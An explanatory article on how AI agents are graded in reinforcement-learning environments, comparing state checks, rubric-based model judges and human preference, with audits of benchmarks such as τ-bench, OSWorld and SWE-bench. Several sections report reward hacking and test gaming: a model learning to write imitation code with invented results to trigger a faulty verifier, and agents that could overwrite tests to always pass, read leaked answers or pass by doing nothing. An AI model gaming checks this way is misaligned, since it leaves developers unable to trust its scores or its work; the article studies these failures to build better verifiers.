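# Grading AI agents in training environments: programmatic checks, rubrics and human preference compared

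## What is being graded, and what are the three ways to grade it?

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, search records, fill in forms and send messages, working step by step until it treats the job as finished. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a job many times, something scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Office work has no rules that determine the score, as chess does, so a developer who wants to train an agent on refunds, spreadsheets or expense reports must first build a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

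### Environments, tasks and attempts

The practice takes place in an environment, a simulated system with its own files, databases, applications and tools. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb, of a Bloomberg terminal and of Excel. They also report fast growth in "enterprise workflows", such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record. A task is an instruction to the agent in an environment, together with the means of scoring the attempt. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. (People in the industry use both words loosely, and some say "environment" for a single task with everything it needs.)

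At the start of an attempt, software sets the environment to its starting condition and gives the agent an instruction. The agent then acts, sees the result and acts again, in a loop. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a shared interface for this process. One command starts the attempt, and another submits an action and returns what the agent now sees, a numeric reward and whether the attempt is over. The wording of the instruction also affects how often agents succeed. On calendar tasks built by the data company Turing, agents succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the instruction gave the calendar's exact identifier, but roughly 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

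After an attempt ends, a grader can examine the trajectory and the final state. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, did and produced. The final state is the condition of the environment at the end, including its files and database records. The two may not match. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the grader needs to check whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

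A verifier, or grader, then assigns the score. It may be a program, a model or a person. Usually the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm compares their scores. It makes the model's choices in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and its choices in the other attempts less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task, as Barber and Denain point out. The score is the algorithm's only evidence of whether the work was good.

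### A refund, attempted three times

An environment might simulate an online shop, with a database of orders and payments and tools for issuing refunds and sending messages. A customer is returning an $86 lamp but keeping a $24 shade from the same order. The agent must refund only the lamp, to the original card, and write to the customer with the amount and the date the money will arrive.

- Attempt A refunds $86 to the right card, but the message gives the wrong date.
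- Attempt B refunds $86 to the right card, and the message gives the right amount and the right date.
- Attempt C sends a message with the right amount and the right date, but refunds both items, $110 in all.

Attempts A and B leave identical payment records. Attempt C's message could be B's, word for word.

The task is similar to but simpler than those in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known customer service benchmark. In *τ-bench*, one language model plays the customer while the agent being tested looks up orders, consults a written policy and changes the shop's database. In one task, the customer returns a water bottle and also asks for some dollar figures.

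### The three methods

A programmatic check is code that tests the final state or the output and always returns the same verdict for the same input. In τ-bench, the code compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one the task's author determined to be correct, and searches the agent's messages for the figures the customer needed. An attempt scores zero unless it passes both tests. Scoring this way is quick, but it required Yao and colleagues to write each task so that only one outcome was right, and they reran and reworded instructions until no ambiguity remained.

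A rubric is a list of written criteria for one task, each judged met or unmet and usually weighted. For the refund, one criterion might be that the message states when the money will arrive, and another that its tone suits a customer who has had to send something back. A person can apply a rubric, but in training this is normally done by a language model, called the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common form in which properties the developer wants have positive weights and those the developer doesn't want have negative weights. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the score is a weighted total between 0 and 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics as a middle ground between checks with a definite right answer and human preference, and notes that a check against a known answer is formally a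 rubric with a single criterion.

In grading by human preference, a person sees two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. This pairwise preference shows which attempt the person preferred, but not how good either one is. Since people cannot read every attempt in a long training run, developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which attempt people would choose. The reward model then scores new attempts by itself. NVIDIA's *Verification Patterns*, a guide for builders of environments, lists this as a separate pattern, alongside matching a reference answer, checking the resulting state and asking a model to judge. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features, such as the length of a response.

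### What is inspected, and who judges

The three ways of grading differ on two separate axes, so they don't fall on a single scale from strict to lenient or from mechanical to human. The first axis is what the verifier inspects, which can be the state the agent left behind, the product it made (here a message, elsewhere a report or a slide deck), or its conduct along the way. The second is who or what does the judging, which can be code, a model or a person.

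Industry documents often mix up what a grader inspects and how it reaches a verdict. Scale AI, which sells training data and environments, lists state checks, log checks and rubric checks side by side in the documentation for its simulated websites. "State" and "log" describe what the verifier inspects, while "rubric" describes how it reaches a verdict. Anthropic classifies graders only by whether the judge is code, a model or a human, and adds that any of them may examine either the transcript or the outcome. In its sample task, a refund for a frustrated customer, code confirms that the refund went through. Code also checks the agent's conduct by requiring it to verify the customer's identity and finish within ten turns. A model with a rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy.

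Models can also grade work other than prose. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier built at Microsoft in which a model examines screenshots of the agent's work and returns separate results for how well the agent carried out the task and whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for how it carried out the task and still fail on the outcome.

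In practice, programs mostly inspect state, rubrics mostly cover product and conduct, and a person choosing between two attempts mostly reacts to the product. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes how checks of the final state accept any route that ends in the right place and overlook efficiency and the quality of the interaction. That limit comes from looking only at the end state, so a person who saw only the database would miss the same things. When a rubric catches a fault that a program missed, the reason may simply be that the judge read the agent's message while the program checked the payments table.

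### How a verifier can be wrong

A grader can err by passing a bad attempt (a false pass) or failing a good one (a false fail). Yao and colleagues concede that their own scheme allows a false pass, because an agent that issues a return without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's policy but can still receive full marks. The Agentic AI Foundation's article describes false fails in a project to train a model to paint watercolours by writing code. If the rendering software timed out or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt scored zero, just as a bad painting would. The developer, Sergio Paniego, changed the system to leave those attempts out of training.

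Suppose a verifier grades 100 attempts, of which 40 are really good.

| | Verifier passes it | Verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts (40) | 36 | 4 (false fails) |
| Bad attempts (60) | 9 (false passes) | 51 |

Precision is the share of passed attempts that deserved to pass, here 36 of 45, or 0.80. Recall is the share of good attempts that the verifier passed, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. The two can differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites rule-based checkers of mathematical answers with a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Such checkers almost never pass a wrong answer, but they reject roughly one right answer in ten, often because of its format or notation.

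The verifier in the table agrees with the truth on 87 of 100 attempts, but this overstates how well it grades, because some agreement happens by chance. If only 10 of 100 attempts were good, a verifier that failed every attempt would still be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. Chance agreement depends on how many attempts the verifier passes and how many are actually good. In the table it is 0.51, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.73. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the verifier that fails every attempt.

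Correcting for chance agreement can lower a judge's score sharply. When Rosset and colleagues tested an older automatic judge, WebVoyager, against human labels on 140 trajectories, its verdicts matched the labels 67% of the time, but its kappa was 0.31. It passed 45% of the attempts that people had labeled failures. There is no agreed threshold for a good kappa, and the human labels are also uncertain. On a second set of trajectories, hired annotators who independently judged whether the agent had succeeded reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 with one another. When human labels are the only reference, a verifier can hardly be expected to match them more closely than people match each other.

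### Why an error costs more in training than in a benchmark

A false pass in a benchmark only makes the reported score too high, but in training the algorithm pushes the model towards whatever the verifier rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares attempts within a group, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false passes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described the requirement for a task as "high reward must mean the task was actually solved".

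Wrongly passing bad attempts is a bigger problem on hard tasks, because there are more failures to pass and fewer successes. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks on which the model succeeds at least occasionally, say once in 64 attempts. On such a task, a verifier that passes 5% of bad attempts would reward about three of the 63 failures along with the one success. About three quarters of the attempts it rewards would be bad, though the same verifier would look reliable on easier tasks.

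The harm caused by grading errors depends on whether they have a pattern. Random errors don't consistently reward any particular bad habit, so they weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi give the signal's strength as one minus the sum of the two error rates. The verifier in the table passes 15% of bad attempts and fails 10% of good ones, which leaves 75% of the signal. If the errors have a pattern, the model can learn to trigger them and earn a high score without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking.

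In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich trained small models on sums with decimals, planting faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. Failing correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, since the model stopped using that format and caught up. The researchers also made the verifier pass any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, still did mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Such a collapse could happen even when the false-pass rate was very low at the start, so an audit before training would not have predicted it.

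Those faults were artificial, and natural ones can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a real set of programming tests that accepts some wrong programs. The false passes recur on particular tasks, so they don't average out as random errors would. But the amount of wrong code that earned credit stayed flat during training, the average effect on problems outside the training set was bounded, and the models still improved. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between the two kinds of results to whether the model can find and repeat the behaviour that triggers the error. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics, with some from code. They found audits of verifiers for agents working in simulated offices, but no study that had trained such an agent and measured how the verifier's errors affected it.

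## How does a programmatic check of the final state work, and where does it fail?

To grade an attempt by its final state, a program needs a fixed starting state, a way to read the environment afterwards, and a specification of the changes the task called for. Many of the errors auditors have found are in that specification. Setting up and reading the environment also go wrong more often than one might expect.

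### From starting state to verdict

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with a browser, an office suite, a mail program and an image editor. Each attempt begins from a snapshot, a stored copy of a virtual machine that software can restore at any time. A configuration file then downloads the task's files, opens the right documents and arranges the windows, so that the agent starts partway through a piece of work. Storing a full snapshot for each task instead would have taken gigabytes per task.

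Scores are comparable only if every attempt at a task starts from the same state. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes a task from the lab's own benchmark that asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor. The setup script moved the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading.

The agent must also have no access to the answers or to the check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two failures of this kind. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, left correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Even without the password,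 an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

When the agent stops, OSWorld's software saves open files or reopens programs. A "getter" function then extracts the relevant part of the final state, and an evaluator function judges it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookies and the evaluator looks for any that belong to Amazon. Much office software offers no convenient way to do this, and Xie and colleagues sometimes had to use reverse engineering, for example to decrypt account details in the mail program. They needed 134 different evaluation functions for the 369 tasks. A graduate student took about two hours to write and examine the evaluation for one task, and the whole benchmark took about 1,800 hours.

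The last step is to check for damage. An agent that edits the right file may also have deleted another, so Zhu and colleagues advise that the comparison include parts of the environment that the task should not change.

### The check for the refund

For the lamp and the shade, the check might look like this:

```
start = copy of the shop's database before the attempt
end   = copy of the shop's database after the attempt

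new_payments = payments in end that are not in start

PASS if all of these hold:
    new_payments has exactly one row
    that row is a refund of $86.00 on this order
    that row goes to the card that paid for the order
    apart from that row and the message log,
        end is identical to start
otherwise FAIL
```

Attempts A and B each add one refund of $86 to the right card, and both pass. Attempt C fails because it refunds $110.

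A passes when it should fail, because its message gives the customer the wrong date and the code checks everything except the message log. The developer could add a search of the message for the right date, much as τ-bench searches for dollar figures. If the money will arrive on March 14, a search for "March 14" would fail A. But it would also fail an agent that correctly writes the date as "14 March", and pass one that lists every date in the month. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench itself can pass an agent for listing everything. In 2% of its airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the target was text copied from the database, so an agent that copied the entire database into the conversation would pass.

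Suppose attempt D sends two partial refunds of $43 to the right card. The customer gets the right amount, but the check fails the attempt because it added two rows instead of one. If the shop allows multiple payments, this is a false fail. Testing the total instead of the number of rows would fix it, but would also pass an attempt that sent 86 refunds of one dollar. If the shop requires a single payment, D is wrong, and the instruction should have included that rule.

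### Comparing with a target, or testing assertions

The refund code mixes two techniques that designers often use separately. One is to compare the entire final state with a target, as τ-bench does. The agent scores zero if the final state differs from the target at all, so each task must have only one right outcome. If an instruction doesn't specify how the customer wants to pay, for instance, the simulated customer may choose differently each time, and the final database will vary. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task with few or no successes.

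The alternative is to test assertions, which are statements that must be true of the final state. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) used them in *τ²-Bench*, a successor benchmark about telephone support in which the simulated customer can also act, for example by changing settings on a simulated phone. They built the tasks from small parts, each with its own functions. For example, an initialization function switches on airplane mode, a solution function switches it off, and an assertion function tests whether the phone is connected. Combining parts from 15 groups gave 2,285 tasks, of which they used 114. Software checked that every task remained unsolved until all its solution functions had been applied, and that the assertions then held.

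Assertions let the agent reach the goal in any way, but they check only what somebody thought to write down. In the telephone tasks, success depends only on the assertions, so an agent that restored the connection and also turned on a roaming service nobody had asked for would pass unless an assertion covered roaming. Assertions therefore tend to produce false passes. A full comparison would catch the roaming, but it tends to produce false fails because it would also fail an agent that solved the problem in a way the author had not foreseen.

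Assertions also allow partial credit, which matters more as tasks get longer. OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI, it grades them against many weighted checkpoints, and its leaderboard reports both the share of tasks completed in full and the average share of checkpoints met.

### Software tests

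When the task is to repair a program, the final state is the edited code, and the natural way to check it is to run it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a reported problem and the code from before the repair.

Two sets of tests then decide the score, as OpenAI (2026) explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass before and after a correct fix and show whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent doesn't see the tests, and its code must pass all of them. Like the line in the refund check that requires the rest of the database to be identical, regression tests catch unintended changes, but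 only to behavior that somebody has written a test for.

The benchmark reuses tests that developers had already written for their own projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes how the benchmark's builders searched popular projects for merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. They kept those that were linked to a reported problem and included changes to the tests, then ran the tests to confirm that they failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. This method provides a large supply of real problems, but the developer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and an agent may solve the problem in a different way.

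### Producing checks in bulk

If each check takes two hours to write, 32,000 checks would take one person about 32 years of full-time work. Training can use that many tasks, so developers have started using agents to write them.

In software, the tests already exist, and the work is in getting old code to run. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a group of agents that rebuild the environment for each problem. With a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, they produced 269 valid tasks from 671 reported problems, at an average of 4.5 cents per task. Some tests failed on the original code only because they couldn't run, for example because they called a function that the developer's fix had added. The researchers judged these unsuitable for a benchmark because they can make a model look weaker than it is.

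Another approach is to insert bugs into working software. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of the field, describes how SWE-smith does this and keeps a bug only if it makes at least one passing test fail. Endless Terminals, which generates command-line tasks, has a strong model try each task 16 times and discards any task the model never solves. This removes about half of the tasks left after the earlier stages. The filter cannot distinguish broken tasks from ones that are too hard for the model, so it presumably discards some good tasks too.

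In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended bulk production to desktop and web applications, where no ready-made tests exist. Their main worry was that an agent that both builds the finished state and writes the check will tend to test for its own way of building it. In the refund example, such a check might look for the exact wording the agent happened to put in the payment's reference field. They therefore split the work between two agents separated by what they call an information barrier.

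The first agent, the Generator, writes one script that creates the starting state and another that carries out the task, and runs them on two virtual machines. The second agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. It has the instruction and can read the state of both machines, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts or working directory. It breaks the task into smaller criteria and adds up a score between 0 and 1. Both agents also consult a guide to each application that lists known traps. For example, a common Python library for spreadsheets returns a formula's text instead of the number it produces, unless the program asks for the stored result.

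A third agent coordinates the other two and accepts their work when five conditions hold:

- the script for the starting state runs without error
- the script for the finished state runs without error
- the reward function gives the finished state exactly 1
- the reward function gives the starting state exactly 0
- the reward function contains nothing from a list of forbidden patterns, such as credit for the mere existence of a file, or a comment that claims a check which no code performs.

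If any condition fails, the Discriminator writes feedback and the Generator revises its scripts, for up to five rounds.

The refund check above would meet all five conditions, but it still gets A and D wrong. It correctly rejects the untouched database and accepts one with a single refund of $86. Those two results are little evidence that it would be right about the many other states in which an agent might leave the environment.

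Wang and colleagues added two filters to catch some of the remaining problems. The first had language models from different families vote on each task, which removed about 3,100. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task several times, and both the reward function and a model looking at the final screenshot scored the attempts. If the two scores repeatedly differed, the task went back for repair. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks that were never solved or trivially easy. Together the filters discarded about 12% of the tasks that had met the five conditions.

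Wang and colleagues report 32,112 finished sets of instruction, environment and reward function in their paper, and 32,122 on their project page. The sets cover 16 desktop applications and 94 imitations of web applications. The imitations simplify grading because each can return a list of the fields that have changed since the start. The list omits fields such as the time an item was last viewed, so viewing an item doesn't count as a change.

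Wang and colleagues trained two open Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of these sets. They first had the models imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (35 billion parameters) | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Larger (397 billion parameters) | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Smaller | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
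| Larger | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Imitation alone left the smaller model at about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, so its gain there came from reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, scores rose with the number of training tasks and showed no sign of leveling off at around 12,000 tasks. The agents also learned to put several actions into one step, which shortened their attempts by 33–45%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the number of steps.

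The largest training runs happened only once each, so chance may account for part of the differences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. OSWorld-Verified has the same limitation because it grades final states with the same kind of code as the training tasks. The smaller gains on WebArena, whose websites were not part of the training, are probably a better guide to how well the skill carries over.

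### What audits have found

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. In seven of the ten, the grader's result did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Seven of the ten also had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or could not pass despite having it.

A check of the final state can pass an agent that does nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow it. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that sends only empty replies passes these tasks. Its score of 38% on the airline tasks was higher than that of an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. OSWorld avoids this problem in its 30 impossible tasks by requiring the agent to declare that the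 task cannot be done. An agent that declared every task impossible would still score 8%.

Other checks were too weak. KernelBench tested code with random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, looked for the command "SLEEP" in a database log as evidence of one type of attack. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until Zhu and colleagues corrected it. They also cite earlier work that found agents passed 5.2% of tasks with incorrect repairs on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI had cleaned up.

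OpenAI's audits found tests that were too strict. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified, with three engineers on each problem, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the agent had no way to determine. For example, the tests for one problem from the code-checking tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. One problem description from the mathematics library SymPy covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed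 three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. That amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and nobody audited the 362 outside the sample. Choosing problems this way also made the audit more likely to find tests that are too strict, since these cause repeated failures. It would have missed most tests that are too weak, because models pass them.

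OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. It then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The two reviews differed most over weak tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

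Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which they couldn't have done if 30% of its tasks were impossible to pass. Some tests are too weak, and a model can sometimes pass a test that is too strict by guessing or remembering a detail missing from the description. In its earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were close to impossible from their descriptions alone. In one problem from the web framework Django, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name of a required parameter from a later version of the software. If a model can pass this way during training, it is rewarded for remembering, whereas a test that nothing can pass only wastes the task.

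Checks on desktop software also break over time. Zhu and colleagues found 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks broken because websites had changed since its release, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld before publishing it, and later needed about ten people and two months to deal with some 300 reported problems. It concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

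Many of those problems arose because the code rejected correct solutions. For example, when an instruction asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, an agent could reasonably include or skip the empty line between them. XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks rather than the instructions. The revised checks accepted several correct answers instead of one, allowed some variation in color, and ignored formatting differences that didn't affect a spreadsheet's content.

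After these repairs, Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark task by task and still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. One instruction is to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the check also requires a pickup time of noon. In another task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The check tests only whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes.

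## How is a rubric written and turned into a reward?

Code can easily test whether a spreadsheet's zoom level has gone down, but not whether the text is still readable. A rubric's author can include the criterion "the text is still large enough to read" and have a judge decide whether it is met. The author still has to choose the criteria, word them so that the judge applies them as intended, and decide how to combine the verdicts into one number.

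### Dividing a task into criteria

Surge AI, which supplies training data and environments to AI developers, gives furnishing an office as an example task. A team of six has £3,000 to spend. Everyone except the boss has a limit of £500, standing desks take priority, one employee has a medical need, and desk plants don't count towards anyone's limit. The agent must draft an email to the boss with prices and totals. The rubric has 30 criteria, which cover the arithmetic, the priorities and the writing.

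Some criteria come straight from the instruction, and an expert has to infer others. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) is Surge's main account of how it writes rubrics. For each task, an expert wrote the instruction and a reference response, and then the criteria. A second expert reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Each task has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19.

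### From verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine the judge's verdicts is a weighted average:

```
score = (w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wk·ck) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)
```

c1 is the verdict on the first criterion (1 if met, 0 if not) and w1 is its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes scores comparable between tasks with long rubrics and tasks with short ones.

Gunjal and colleagues used this formula in 2025, when developers used rubrics mostly to evaluate models rather than to train them. One of their questions was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours was an essential criterion, while remarking on the severity of the condition was optional. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall had a weight of 0.9.

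The weights seem to have mattered less than the range of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, one trained with them scored 37.2%, and one trained on the essential criteria alone scored 34.9%. They got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights but makes it harder to trace a low score to a particular fault.

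Mehta, Panavas and colleagues divide criteria into three kinds instead:

```
reward = (share of required criteria met)
         + α × (share of bonus criteria met)
         − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)
```

The first term runs from 0 to 1 and weights all required criteria equally. The second adds credit for optional qualities that improve a response, and the third subtracts credit for faults. The developer chooses nonnegative values for α and β, and a term with no criteria counts as zero. The reward can therefore range from −β to 1 + α.

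Bonus criteria are meant only to raise the reward, and penalty criteria only to lower it. But this difference disappears if the training algorithm compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does. The share of penalty criteria violated is one minus the share respected, so the third term equals −β + β × (share respected). The −β is the same for every attempt at the task, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, leaving a bonus for avoiding the fault. In this kind of training, α and β act only as weights, and it makes no difference whether a criterion is labeled a bonus or a penalty.

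### The refund, graded by a rubric

A simple rubric for the lamp and the shade might have five required criteria with equal weights.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded the lamp in full | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent refunded nothing else | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The money went to the original card | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The message gives the amount as $86 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The message gives the right date | 0 | 1 | 1 |
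| **Score** | **0.8** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

The rubric catches the wrong date in A, which the check of the payment records missed. But A gets the same score as C, which paid out $24 too much, because the average doesn't distinguish a mistake in a message from a loss of money.

This can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent makes four attempts and produces A, C and two poor ones that score 0.4 each, but never B. C scores above the group's average of 0.6, so the algorithm makes C's choices more likely, including the choice to refund both items.

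One remedy is to turn "the agent refunded nothing else" into a penalty with β = 1. B still scores 1, A scores 0.75 because it meets three of the four remaining criteria, and C scores 1 − 1 = 0. This is equivalent to giving that criterion four times the weight of each of the others. A stricter remedy is a hard gate. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark in which a solution that fails a "blocker" criterion scores zero whatever else it gets right.

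The scores in the table also assume that the judge can see the payment records. C's message could be the same as B's, so a judge that read only the messages would give both attempts 1.0.

### Rules for criteria that will be used in training

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge set out several rules for rubrics that will serve as a reward. The first is that each criterion should test the smallest unit that still means something, which in the refund rubric is whether the message gives the correct amount, $86. The standard advice is that each criterion should test one thing, but they argue that following it literally can reward answers that are confidently wrong. If the rubric asked separately whether the message mentions an amount, whether the amount is in dollars and whether it is $86, a message that said $110 would meet two of the three criteria.

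The second rule is to follow the user's intent rather than the literal wording. In Surge's example, someone wants to improve their Spanish but is already reading an economics article in Spanish and can summarize it fluently. A rubric based only on the request's wording would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, and a model trained on it would learn to ignore context. Before writing any criteria, the rubric writers read several models' responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why.

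The third rule is to test each criterion on the judge before using it:

1. The author drafts the criterion and grades a reference response by hand.
2. The judge grades the same response. If the two disagree, the author looks for an ambiguity in the wording and revises it.
3. The author changes the response so that the opposite verdict becomes the right one, then checks that the judge changes its verdict as well.

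For the refund, the author could take B's message, change the date and check that the judge now marks the date as wrong. This test can reveal problems that are hard to foresee. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart". The author had to specify that alliteration meant repeating stressed consonants at the start of words.

Surge also puts the right answer into factual criteria, so that the judge only has to compare the agent's answer with it. This is why the refund rubric specifies $86. If the criterion were "the message gives the refunded amount correctly", the verdict on C would be unclear, because the agent should have refunded $86 but refunded $110.

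Authors also test leading models on each task as they write, and adjust the difficulty so that models sometimes succeed. Even an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria would meet all of them only 36% of the time. In June 2026, the best model on Surge's public set of 75 tasks met every criterion on 40.4% of them. Partial credit lets training use attempts that miss some criteria, since a response that meets 28 of 30 gets a higher reward than one that meets 15.

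An experiment at the investment company Vanguard shows how much partial credit can help. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword search queries, using a group of eight attempts at each query. With a pass-or-fail reward, scores differed within only 6.5% of the groups, so the model could learn nothing from the rest. With a reward that combined a rubric score and a graded measure of the search results, scores differed within 44% of the groups. The combined reward improved the retrieval measures by up to about 6–7% over pass-or-fail rewards.

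### Surge's experiments

Surge reports two training experiments. In the first, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 written tasks such as scheduling and business writing. Each task was a single request with no environment to act in. GPT-5-mini judged every criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

The second used CoreCraft, a simulated online seller of computer parts where the agent does customer support. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and rules about which parts fit together. The agent has 23 tools, some of which change records. The data is deliberately untidy. For example, a search returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate whether there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's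 November orders, it received ten, going back only to November 18, and treated the list as complete.

They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with about 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. The judge read the agent's final response, and the reward was again the share of criteria met. The test on 150 held-out tasks was stricter, since an attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

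| Model | Test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Surge's held-out written tasks (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% | +15.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% | +10.1 |
| GLM 4.6 | CoreCraft's held-out tasks (all criteria met) | 25.4% | 36.8% | +11.4 |
| GLM 4.6 | BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
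| GLM 4.6 | τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| GLM 4.6 | Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |

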